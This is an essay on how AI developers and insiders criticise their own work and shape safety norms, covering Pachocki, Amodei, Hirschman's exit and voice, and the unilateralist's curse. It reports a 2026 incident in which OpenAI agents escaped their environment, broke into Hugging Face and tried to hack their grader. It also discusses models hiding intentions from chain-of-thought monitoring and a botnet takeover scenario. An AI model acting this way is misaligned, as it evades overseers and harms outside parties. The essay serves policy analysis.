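# How AI developers examine their own responsibility, and how insiders shape safety norms

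## What it means for AI developers to examine their own work

Since about 2023, the people who build the most capable AI systems have also criticised that work in public, through executives' essays, open letters by staff, resignation notices and company reports on accidents. Some observers see this criticism as one of the few effective checks on a dangerous technology, while others see it as marketing.

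For example, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, included his own company when he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Scaling means training AI systems with more and more computing power.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether a system pursues the goal that someone set for it. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike anything in its training. His long-term worries are mostly about value alignment, which is also harder to check. Engineers can test goal alignment by giving a system many tasks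 and counting how many it does as told, but nobody can list in advance all the unfamiliar situations in which its values will matter.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An insider is a current or former employee or leader of such a company who knows its work firsthand. This includes an engineer who resigned last year, but not a professor who tests the company's released products. Self-scrutiny here means a developer's examination of its own conduct, by individuals or by the company as a whole, with a real possibility of changing course. Its results sometimes become safety norms, which are shared expectations about how to build or release AI, whether or not a law requires them.

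### Three questions an insider can ask

An insider can ask whether to do this work at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, decided in September 2026 that he should not, and left rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he wrote this, and said he believed the company was trying its best. Two people can therefore agree that the danger is grave and still disagree about whether to work there, because that decision also depends on what each thinks he accomplishes by staying.

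How the company should do the work is mostly a matter of unglamorous engineering decisions. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, it hid that reasoning from users. Pachocki explains that the company wanted to avoid any pressure to train the reasoning itself. If trainers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to keep bad intentions out of the text, which would make the text useless to the people who check it for warning signs. In a footnote, he gives a secondary motive, stopping others from copying the model by training on its outputs. Safety and commercial interest both favored hiding the reasoning, so this case is a poor guide to what the company does when they conflict.

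Several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out which safeguards each model capability triggers. No company alone can make such policies mandatory across the field. Pachocki wants governments and others to turn them into safety requirements that developers must meet to continue development, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

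It helps to keep the questions separate, because people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. A researcher can believe that the whole field should slow down, that her own company should not slow down alone, and that she should stay there. Someone who hears only the first belief will call her a hypocrite. She may be one, but the three beliefs don't contradict each other.

### Telling self-scrutiny from compliance and publicity

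Compliance means meeting a rule that someone else set. Suppose a law requires a developer to publish the capability level at which it will add safeguards. A developer that publishes the level on time has complied, but self-scrutiny means asking whether the level is too high and lowering it if so, which a legislature would struggle to compel. The two can even conflict, because lawyers who fear a lawsuit have a reason to discourage staff from writing down their doubts.

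Publicity is talk about responsibility that serves to make the speaker look responsible. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, raised this suspicion about the warnings of September 2026. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI answers that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded that no such policy existed yet. Bores's charge is useful because people can check it without guessing at anyone's sincerity, by comparing what a company asks for in an essay with what its lobbyists ask for in a state capitol.

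A rough working test follows from this. The person or company names something specific that could be wrong, and something changes if it is.

"AI may be dangerous" fails the test because the speaker names nothing in particular that he or his company might have got wrong. Pachocki does better by naming alignment and monitoring as unsolved and reporting that OpenAI's own evaluations show it can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. He is weaker on the second half of the test. He promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he does not say which measurement would show the need, so an outsider could hardly tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

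The test measures whether self-criticism leads to change, not whether the critic is honest, so it can miss sincere efforts. A company that looks hard and finds nothing wrong will change nothing, and from outside it resembles a company that never looked. A junior researcher may point out a real fault but have no power to fix it.

### Three earlier ideas

Philip Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, described his attempt to criticise AI while building it. Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, had become convinced that the field was stuck. He found that colleagues accepted only one kind of criticism, that one's own program beat somebody else's on a given problem. He proposed a critical technical practice, in which people who build AI systems also examine the assumptions, metaphors and institutions behind them. When a system gets stuck,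 its builder asks whether the trouble is superficial or a symptom of a deep confusion in the field, revises the underlying idea, builds again, and learns from the next failure. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads Agre as treating AI as a kind of philosophy in mathematical form, with metaphors that history happened to supply.

Agre's own programs show the method at work. AI researchers of the time generally assumed that people act by making a plan and then carrying it out. For a couple of years Agre wrote down small episodes from his daily life, such as trouble with the silverware while washing dishes, and he came to think that routine activity is mostly improvisation in a familiar setting. He wrote a program called RA that moved toy blocks by reasoning afresh at each moment, and his fellow student David Chapman wrote Pengi, which played a video game in a similar way. Some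 years later Agre saw that both programs represented their worlds as seen from above, as if from infinitely far away, and that RA's blocks came with their names attached. He had repeated the field's habit of confusing the world with a description of it, which he had meant to escape. He then gave up on replacing the field's foundations all at once and argued for revising them slowly from within.

That passes the working test on both counts, though Agre was testing a theory of how minds work, not asking whether AI products might hurt people. He did hope that a habit of criticism would make room for ethical argument. He attributes part of the Pengi paper's success to a shift in American military strategy towards autonomous battlefield robots, which happened to suit the paper's technical ideas. Insiders who criticise a field by building something better may find that others want what they built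 and ignore the criticism.

Reflexivity applies the same demand to institutions. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, 2013) lists it as one of four requirements for responsible research, along with anticipating consequences, including the public, and responding to what one learns. A reflexive institution examines its own activities, commitments and assumptions, admits the limits of its knowledge, and recognizes that other people may frame the issue differently. Recognizing other framings is the hardest of these for an AI company. Staff who ask "how do we build this safely?" have already assumed that they will build it, and outsiders may want to contest that assumption. The paper draws on SPICE, a British climate engineering project. Its funders had an independent panel review a planned outdoor test and then postponed it, and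 the project's leader later cancelled it. Institutional reflection can therefore stop an experiment, at least when funders set up a point at which it can be stopped.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the terms for what unhappy insiders do. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that members of a declining organisation, whether a firm, a party or a state, have two basic responses. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people less likely to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. The book became fashionable at once, and *Review Article* (1974), by the political philosopher Brian Barry, treated it as an example of the "in" book before criticising its internal logic in detail.

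Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice fits AI companies imperfectly. People combine the two, as Coxon did when he resigned and posted his reasons on the same day. The idea of decline also has to be broadened. A customer leaves a failing shop because its goods have got worse, whereas a researcher may leave an AI company because its products are improving faster than anyone can make them safe, and most of the people at risk are neither its customers nor its staff. Leaving can also mean taking one's skills to a competitor, which might do nothing for safety.

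### Why insiders matter to safety norms

Insiders know things that outsiders cannot find out on their own. Pachocki expects that AI could soon drive its own development, and he bases this on "internal results" that readers of his essay cannot inspect. Two days after he published the essay, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Until then, people outside the company were debating the state of AI without knowing one of the most important facts about it.

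AI developers also write the first safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the two safety frameworks that Pachocki names, began as company documents, and he proposes them as the starting point for binding standards. A threshold that a few employees picked for internal use could therefore end up in law. Those employees may well be the people best able to pick it, but they work for the firms that the law would restrain. This invites regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to bind them.

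AI developers also have scarce skills, which give them leverage that most employees lack. They can use it for whatever they want, including aims unrelated to safety. In the clearest example, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. The relation to safety was ambiguous, since the staff used their power to overrule the body that was supposed to oversee the company.

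However, as Axios observes, the people with the clearest view of AI's progress also have the strongest reasons to keep the race going. Agre's story suggests that technical training can also make it hard for insiders to see their own assumptions. For years his training led him to read philosophy only as a specification for a machine, and he needed Heidegger, Foucault and a good deal of luck to notice this. He also had money and time, because a fellowship from a foundation that supported military research funded his first five years without requiring him to agree with its politics. An employee of a company in a commercial race may have far less room to think. Insiders are therefore good witnesses to facts but less good judges of the assumptions they bring to those facts. This is one reason to want external oversight as well, meaning checks by people whom the developer does not control and who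 have some power to publish findings, impose penalties or stop work.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
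- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back within five days.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than people, resign.
- June 2024: Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish an open letter asking for a right to warn the public.
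- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests on each other's models.
- September 2025: California enacts a law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers.
- 11–13 July 2026: OpenAI's agents escape their intended environment and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by the dates in OpenAI's own incident report.
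- August 2026: OpenAI publishes that report and says that it has paused part of its frontier development.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 6 September 2026: Pachocki publishes his essay, and OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern".
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon announces that he is leaving Anthropic.

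## The case for building frontier AI while criticising it

Four days after Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry, including Anthropic, to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked for enough delay to let safety work keep up, which he calls pacing, but he did not propose to stop building. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, explains why someone who thinks AI is dangerous would found a company to build it. Amodei and Pachocki work for competitors but hold much the same position, that the work is dangerous and moving too fast and that they should continue it.

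Building frontier AI while criticising it could be a reasoned position or an excuse, depending on whether a catastrophe is less likely with the critics' companies in the field than without them.

### Amodei's reasons for building

Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medicine. By 2016 he was also working on its risks, and he found no easy answer to whether he should be in the field at all. Part of his eventual answer was that the odds of disaster depend heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern them, though people sometimes talk as if the odds were fixed. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what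 is going on inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

If somebody is going to build frontier AI anyway, it matters a good deal who does. Amodei argues that if Anthropic abstained, either humanity would go without the benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology. Anthropic has made a similar point about pausing alone. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports the company's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

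This isn't enough to support Amodei's conclusion. A careful company makes its own models safer, but the careless companies remain, and one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei therefore needs to explain how one company's conduct could change that of the others.

Amodei argues that one company's good safety practice pushes its competitors to match it, which he calls the "race to the top." Publication contributes to this, because other companies can adopt safety techniques they read about, and detailed analyses of the risks help the public oversee companies. His most vivid example is recruiting. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always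 become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He adds that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

The recruiting story is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But he names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check it. A case from September is easier to check. Anthropic promised to let outside assessors work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman replied within the day that OpenAI would do the same. This isn't clean evidence, though, because OpenAI may already have been moving toward this. It had just been through the Hugging Face break-in, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman as saying that pacing had been a major subject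 inside OpenAI for weeks.

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, which can pull the others along with more force, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. (In a footnote he says the strategy still works from further back, but less powerfully.) He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, with many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall, because it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But a company takes the lead by releasing a better model, and its rivals respond to that model as well as to the safety practices that came with it, so a fair assessment of the strategy has to count the acceleration along with the influence.

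He also says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that building it safely is possible. This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because a bad accident would show that one attempt had failed, and a person could still believe that the next might succeed.

### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal to pause made little sense. He asked then what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. His view has some historical support, since alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and they mostly did theory.

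He says today's models can teach developers a lot about how training goes well and how it goes wrong. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on alignment. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for more testing, better interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and "operational excellence".

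Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He believes this has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't see this as only OpenAI's problem, because similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

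Amodei's explanation of the change is about half convincing. It shows why alignment researchers would get more out of an extra year now than in 2023, but not that the time would have been useless for everything else. He counts public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and legislators could have started deliberating without a capable agent to experiment on. He also complains that laws take a long time to pass, which is a reason to have started earlier. And the bacteria argument could be used to postpone pacing every year, because next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. He supports pacing now because he judges that the danger is close, so his case depends heavily on that forecast of 6 to 12 months.

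Anthropic acted on its change of mind by delaying the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on the second essay, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January did not satisfy the company. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's five principles for legislation include a wait of 60 to 90 days for every developer.

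This does better on the working test than Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling "as needed", because it has a date and a delayed training run. Its weak point is that Anthropic decides for itself in January whether it has done enough.

### Pachocki's admissions and his argument from defence

Pachocki says he became alarmed one night in mid-2023, when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He and a colleague sat in the office wondering how to alert others. He then spent three years helping to build those machines, and his essay partly describes how far the safety work has fallen short.

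He explains that developers have two main ways of training a model to behave well, both with known faults. One is to reward the model during training when its actions fit a set of written principles, usually as judged by another AI. This works well in the average case but depends on whether the training covered the right situations. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept to the boundary against manipulating people into helping them, but crossed others, against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. The other way is to draw on what the model absorbed in pretraining, by feeding it well-chosen examples or steering it towards the better-behaved part of what it has read. Later training tends to weaken the effect. If trainers push a model hard enough towards very difficult goals, it can learn to twist its decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

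Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from its training to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will have one soon without help from more powerful AI. So he considers checking a model's behaviour arguably more important than the training methods. OpenAI's main bet was to read the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, and to avoid rewarding or punishing what it writes there.

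Pachocki gives several causes for the decline of this method. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer keep them cleanly separate from the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. Two of these causes come from making the product more useful, so care in the laboratory alone will not reverse them. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by adding direct monitoring of the network's internals. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

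The strongest argument he sees for continuing to train smarter models is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. Someone may deliberately train an agent to do harm, and that agent may go further than its operator intended. Others may use AI to engineer pathogens. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

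The argument is convincing about attackers who would exist whatever OpenAI did, such as a criminal group with a stolen model. It is much less convincing about danger from the frontier itself, because each new model from a leading company is one more thing everybody else has to defend against. It also assumes an aligned defender, and Pachocki has just explained that nobody can reliably produce one or check that they have. He mentions a narrow window for using the best available models to improve the security of critical systems. That is a reason to give defenders existing models quickly, which requires no new training run.

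He has a second reason, which fits Amodei's 2023 view. Much of the concrete progress on alignment has come from general progress in AI. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers made the early assistants work and behave better, and researchers couldn't read a chain of thought until models produced one. A company that stopped improving its models might therefore also stop finding ways to make them safe.

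Even so, companies choose what to improve. Pachocki says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more effort, but does not prioritise this because it sees self-improvement and automating alignment research as urgent. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. He would rather have models that were worse at improving themselves and better at mathematics or medicine, but thinks competition pushes companies the other way. He also objected to Pachocki's claim that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly better aligned" than the one before it, and asked for a more precise claim, such as how much less often it misbehaves in typical tasks.

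That complaint bears on the mandatory safety bars that Pachocki wants. For each more capable model, the developer would have to make a safety case, an argument from evidence that the system is safe enough. Showing that a model is "better aligned" would not meet any useful bar. An auditor needs a quantity to measure, and the measurement method OpenAI has relied on most is becoming less reliable. A regulator that enforced the bar seriously might well have to stop companies for lack of evidence before it found a clearly dangerous model. Pachocki seems to accept this, since he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared bars exist.

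### The participation argument in numbers

Both men believe it is better for their companies to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Some arithmetic shows how much must be true for them to be right. The numbers here are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 10% if a certain company did not exist. The company's presence speeds up the race, which leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by a fraction a. Its better norms spread to the rest of the field and cut the resulting risk by a fraction s. The risk with the company in the field is then

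10% × (1 + a) × (1 − s).

The company helps only if this comes to less than 10%, so s must be greater than a/(1 + a). With a at 20%, speed raises the risk from 10% to 12%, and the norms have to cut more than 2 of those 12 points, or about 17%. The starting figure of 10% drops out, so the threshold is the same for optimists and pessimists about AI. The norms need to cut the risk by only about 5% if the company hardly affects the pace, with a at 5%, but by half if its speed doubles the risk.

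Because s measures the reduction in risk from the whole field, a company doesn't raise it just by keeping its own models safe, unless people use them in place of riskier ones. Amodei's case therefore depends heavily on the race to the top.

The size of a depends largely on how close the competitors are. If the next company is three months behind, the leader's disappearance would set the frontier back by about three months, and a is small. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which supports his case. But the gap doesn't account for how companies affect each other's pace. A close rival makes the leader hurry, and one company's commercial success brings in money for all of them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If he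 is right, the departure of either would considerably reduce the pressure on the other, and a is larger than the few months' gap suggests.

### Mowshowitz's criticism

Mowshowitz replies to the November essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He describes Amodei's premise as the "operational excellence theory of alignment", the belief that competent builders with a moderate amount of caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and says Amodei has to assert it because nothing else would justify the strategy. He grants that the belief contains some truth, since builders can certainly make things much worse by blundering, and safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems apart from the economic and social ones.

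He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. If he is right, s has a ceiling. Suppose the best company's practices would remove only 15% of the risk even if every developer copied them. With a at 20%, no amount of influence would make the company's presence worthwhile. Pachocki's essay supports this objection more strongly than Amodei's supports the opposite view. If nobody knows how a model's values will carry over to new situations, a company can follow every procedure perfectly and still not know whether the model it has built is safe.

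Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its competitors into both. It races towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can lead the race to the top. He points to the footnote in which Amodei acknowledges that a company can still pursue the race to the top without being in the lead. A company in second or joint first place might have most of the influence while speeding up AI development less, and Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic should want more than that.

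Mowshowitz is milder about recruiting, and calls it a cool dynamic. He worries a little that candidates who want to show they fit Anthropic's culture will cite X whether or not it affected their decision, giving the companies they turn down a false idea of how much X matters, but he says the effects are usually good. He reads the record Amodei appeals to as showing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances that are hard to see from outside. He still supports much of what Amodei asks of legislators.

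### The unilateralist's curse

A further problem arises when several companies separately judge whether their own effect is good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each honestly estimates, with some random error, whether the step would do good. If the step is in fact harmful, most of them will probably see that. But the step is taken if even one agent overestimates its value enough to go ahead, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The more agents there are, the more likely it is that one will make this mistake.

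Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He at first decided to tell no one, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on an atomic bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he did harm. Rotblat's reason for starting was close to the one that Amodei gives about authoritarian states.

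If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This applies to the participation argument. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a is 20%, so a company that joins reduces the risk only if s is above about 17%. If the true s is 10%, joining raises the risk by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Suppose also that five companies estimate s independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each company has about a one in four chance of overestimating s by at least 7 points, or two thirds of a standard deviation, and so wrongly concluding that joining helps. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about 77%.

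The result depends on the assumptions, and changing them one at a time shows how.

| Assumption | Chance that a given firm wrongly goes ahead | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no bias | 25% | 77% |
| Every estimate runs 5 points too high on average | 43% | 94% |
| All five firms make the same error | 25% | 25% |
| Each firm demands an extra 10-point margin | 5% | 22% |

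The first row assumes that the firms care only about the common good, as Bostrom and colleagues do in their model, to show that the curse can arise without greed. Real companies stand to make a lot of money if they decide that their presence helps, and the second row shows the effect of a modest bias towards that conclusion. The third row shows an effect in the opposite direction. People at the leading laboratories read the same papers and often used to work together, so their errors are surely not independent, and the true figure for unbiased firms would lie between 25% and 77%.

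The last row follows a remedy in the paper. Before acting, each agent should ask what the step would be worth if she were the most optimistic person to have considered it. A careful bidder at an auction reasons the same way, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the prize the most. In the paper's worked example, projects' true values vary around zero as widely as the agents' errors do, and four agents do best if each acts only when her estimate is at least one standard deviation above break-even. A founder who followed this rule would want to believe that s was about 27%, not just 17%, before starting a company.

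A critic can reply that this rule would have stopped a lot of good things. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have done more good than harm in the past, since so much progress came from dissidents. The post gives Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples, but grants that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution. A lone doctor who is wrong about washing hands does limited damage, so the historical record is a poor guide to cases where one mistake could be irreversible.

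A better reason to discount the curse here is that building AI involves a series of decisions rather than a single one. A company that joined by mistake can realise this and slow down or leave, whereas someone who has published the design of a bomb can't take it back. But this helps only if the company is willing to revise its estimate after it has taken investors' money and hired thousands of people.

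### If every company can reason this way

The obvious objection to the participation argument is that any developer can use it. If Anthropic may build because others will build anyway, so may OpenAI, and each company's work then helps to justify the other's. Pachocki describes similar reasoning at OpenAI. He writes that the company sought far more computing power because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AI does to the world. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this, too, is the only way to stay there. Yet he also says that greatly accelerating the research may not be the right thing for researchers to do collectively, even though he thinks each company has a reason to do it.

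Amodei and Pachocki's answer is coordination. If all the leading developers slow down together under rules they cannot escape, the problem largely goes away. When a common limit sets the pace, one more company no longer speeds up the field, so *a* falls towards zero and even a small improvement in norms makes the company's presence worthwhile. The curse also weakens, because a group that decides together can use the average of its members' estimates instead of acting on the highest. In the example above, the average of five independent estimates would wrongly favour going ahead only about 7% of the time, compared with a 77% chance that at least one firm would wrongly go ahead if each decided alone.

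A voluntary agreement would not achieve this. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies in reverse, when one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. If a slowdown needs all five firms, and each has a one in four chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is again 76%.

Amodei's September plan therefore relies on governments. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes a plan in which developers in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints tied to capabilities. A model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer took the next step. Because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel, he asked the American government to sponsor the talks and exempt them from antitrust law. In the meantime, he wants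 companies to set standards voluntarily.

His competitors Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the idea, Alberto reports. But Musk supported a weaker version. According to Outlook India, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies before any release.

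Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Donald Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation and more so about international restraint, but it warns against assuming that political will cannot change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world.

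Coordinated pacing is therefore a good goal, but it only partly settles what a company should do in the meantime. Until a rule binds every company, each has to guess at its own a and s. It can fairly count its lobbying for such a rule towards s, if the lobbying makes the rule more likely. This may be the best reason for criticising the work while doing it, because a legislator may listen to a warning from the head of a leading laboratory that she would ignore from anyone else. She may also notice, as Dave Karpf did in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that the man giving the warning was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares in his company.

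## The case for staying and speaking up

An ordinary engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI can't slow her company down. If she resigns, the company will fill her post, perhaps with somebody who worries less. People who favour staying think she does more good by pressing for changes from inside with her colleagues, which Hirschman calls voice. She hears about problems while there is still time to fix them, and her managers have a reason to listen because she would be hard to replace. But she depends on the company for her pay, shares and access to the facts, so it has much control over whether anyone hears her.

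### What gives staff leverage and what weakens it

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The threat was powerful largely because their skills were scarce, but also because almost everyone joined in and had another job waiting. Employees who campaign about safety have never made up close to that share of a company's staff, and no rival has offered to hire them all.

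Insiders also have knowledge that other people want. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the comments that employees left under a staff letter in July 2026. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians still suspect the companies' claims are marketing, while people inside the companies argue about whether AI will advance itself beyond their control in two years or in four.

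An insider's warning is credible partly because she could lose money if people act on it. This holds only when the action would lose her employer money. If her company is ahead of its competitors and she calls for limits on every company, she may also be protecting the value of her shares.

The leverage from scarce skills may not last. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the same comments that he had written his own code a year earlier, but now gives Anthropic's model Claude high-level instructions and it runs the experiments. His colleague Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. A company will worry less about a threat to walk out if its models can do much of the staff's work, so employees who want to bargain over safety have a reason to do it soon.

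Equity weakens employees' voice in two ways. A company may threaten to take away a critic's shares or block their sale, since a private company largely decides when its staff can sell. Even without a threat, employees whose savings depend on the company's valuation have a reason to hope that the danger is exaggerated.

Confidentiality agreements usually let an employee say that she is worried but not reveal the test result that worries her, so outsiders hear her opinion without the evidence for it.

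Most American employers can also dismiss people without giving a reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, and those colleagues may decide that objecting isn't worth the risk.

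Loyalty is harder to assess. Loyal employees complain to their managers first, which gives the company a chance to fix the problem quickly, but nobody outside learns that they objected or whether they had any influence.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

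Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, disclosed the terms on 17 May 2024, a few days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and said he was embarrassed that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May, Piper published company documents that contained the provision and were signed by senior executives, including Altman. Within about a day, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless that promise was mutual.

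A threat like this works when people sign, and the company needs to carry it out only against those who don't. That weakens Altman's point that OpenAI had never carried it out. The agreement also forbade people to reveal that it existed, so outsiders could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for satisfaction.

### A Right to Warn

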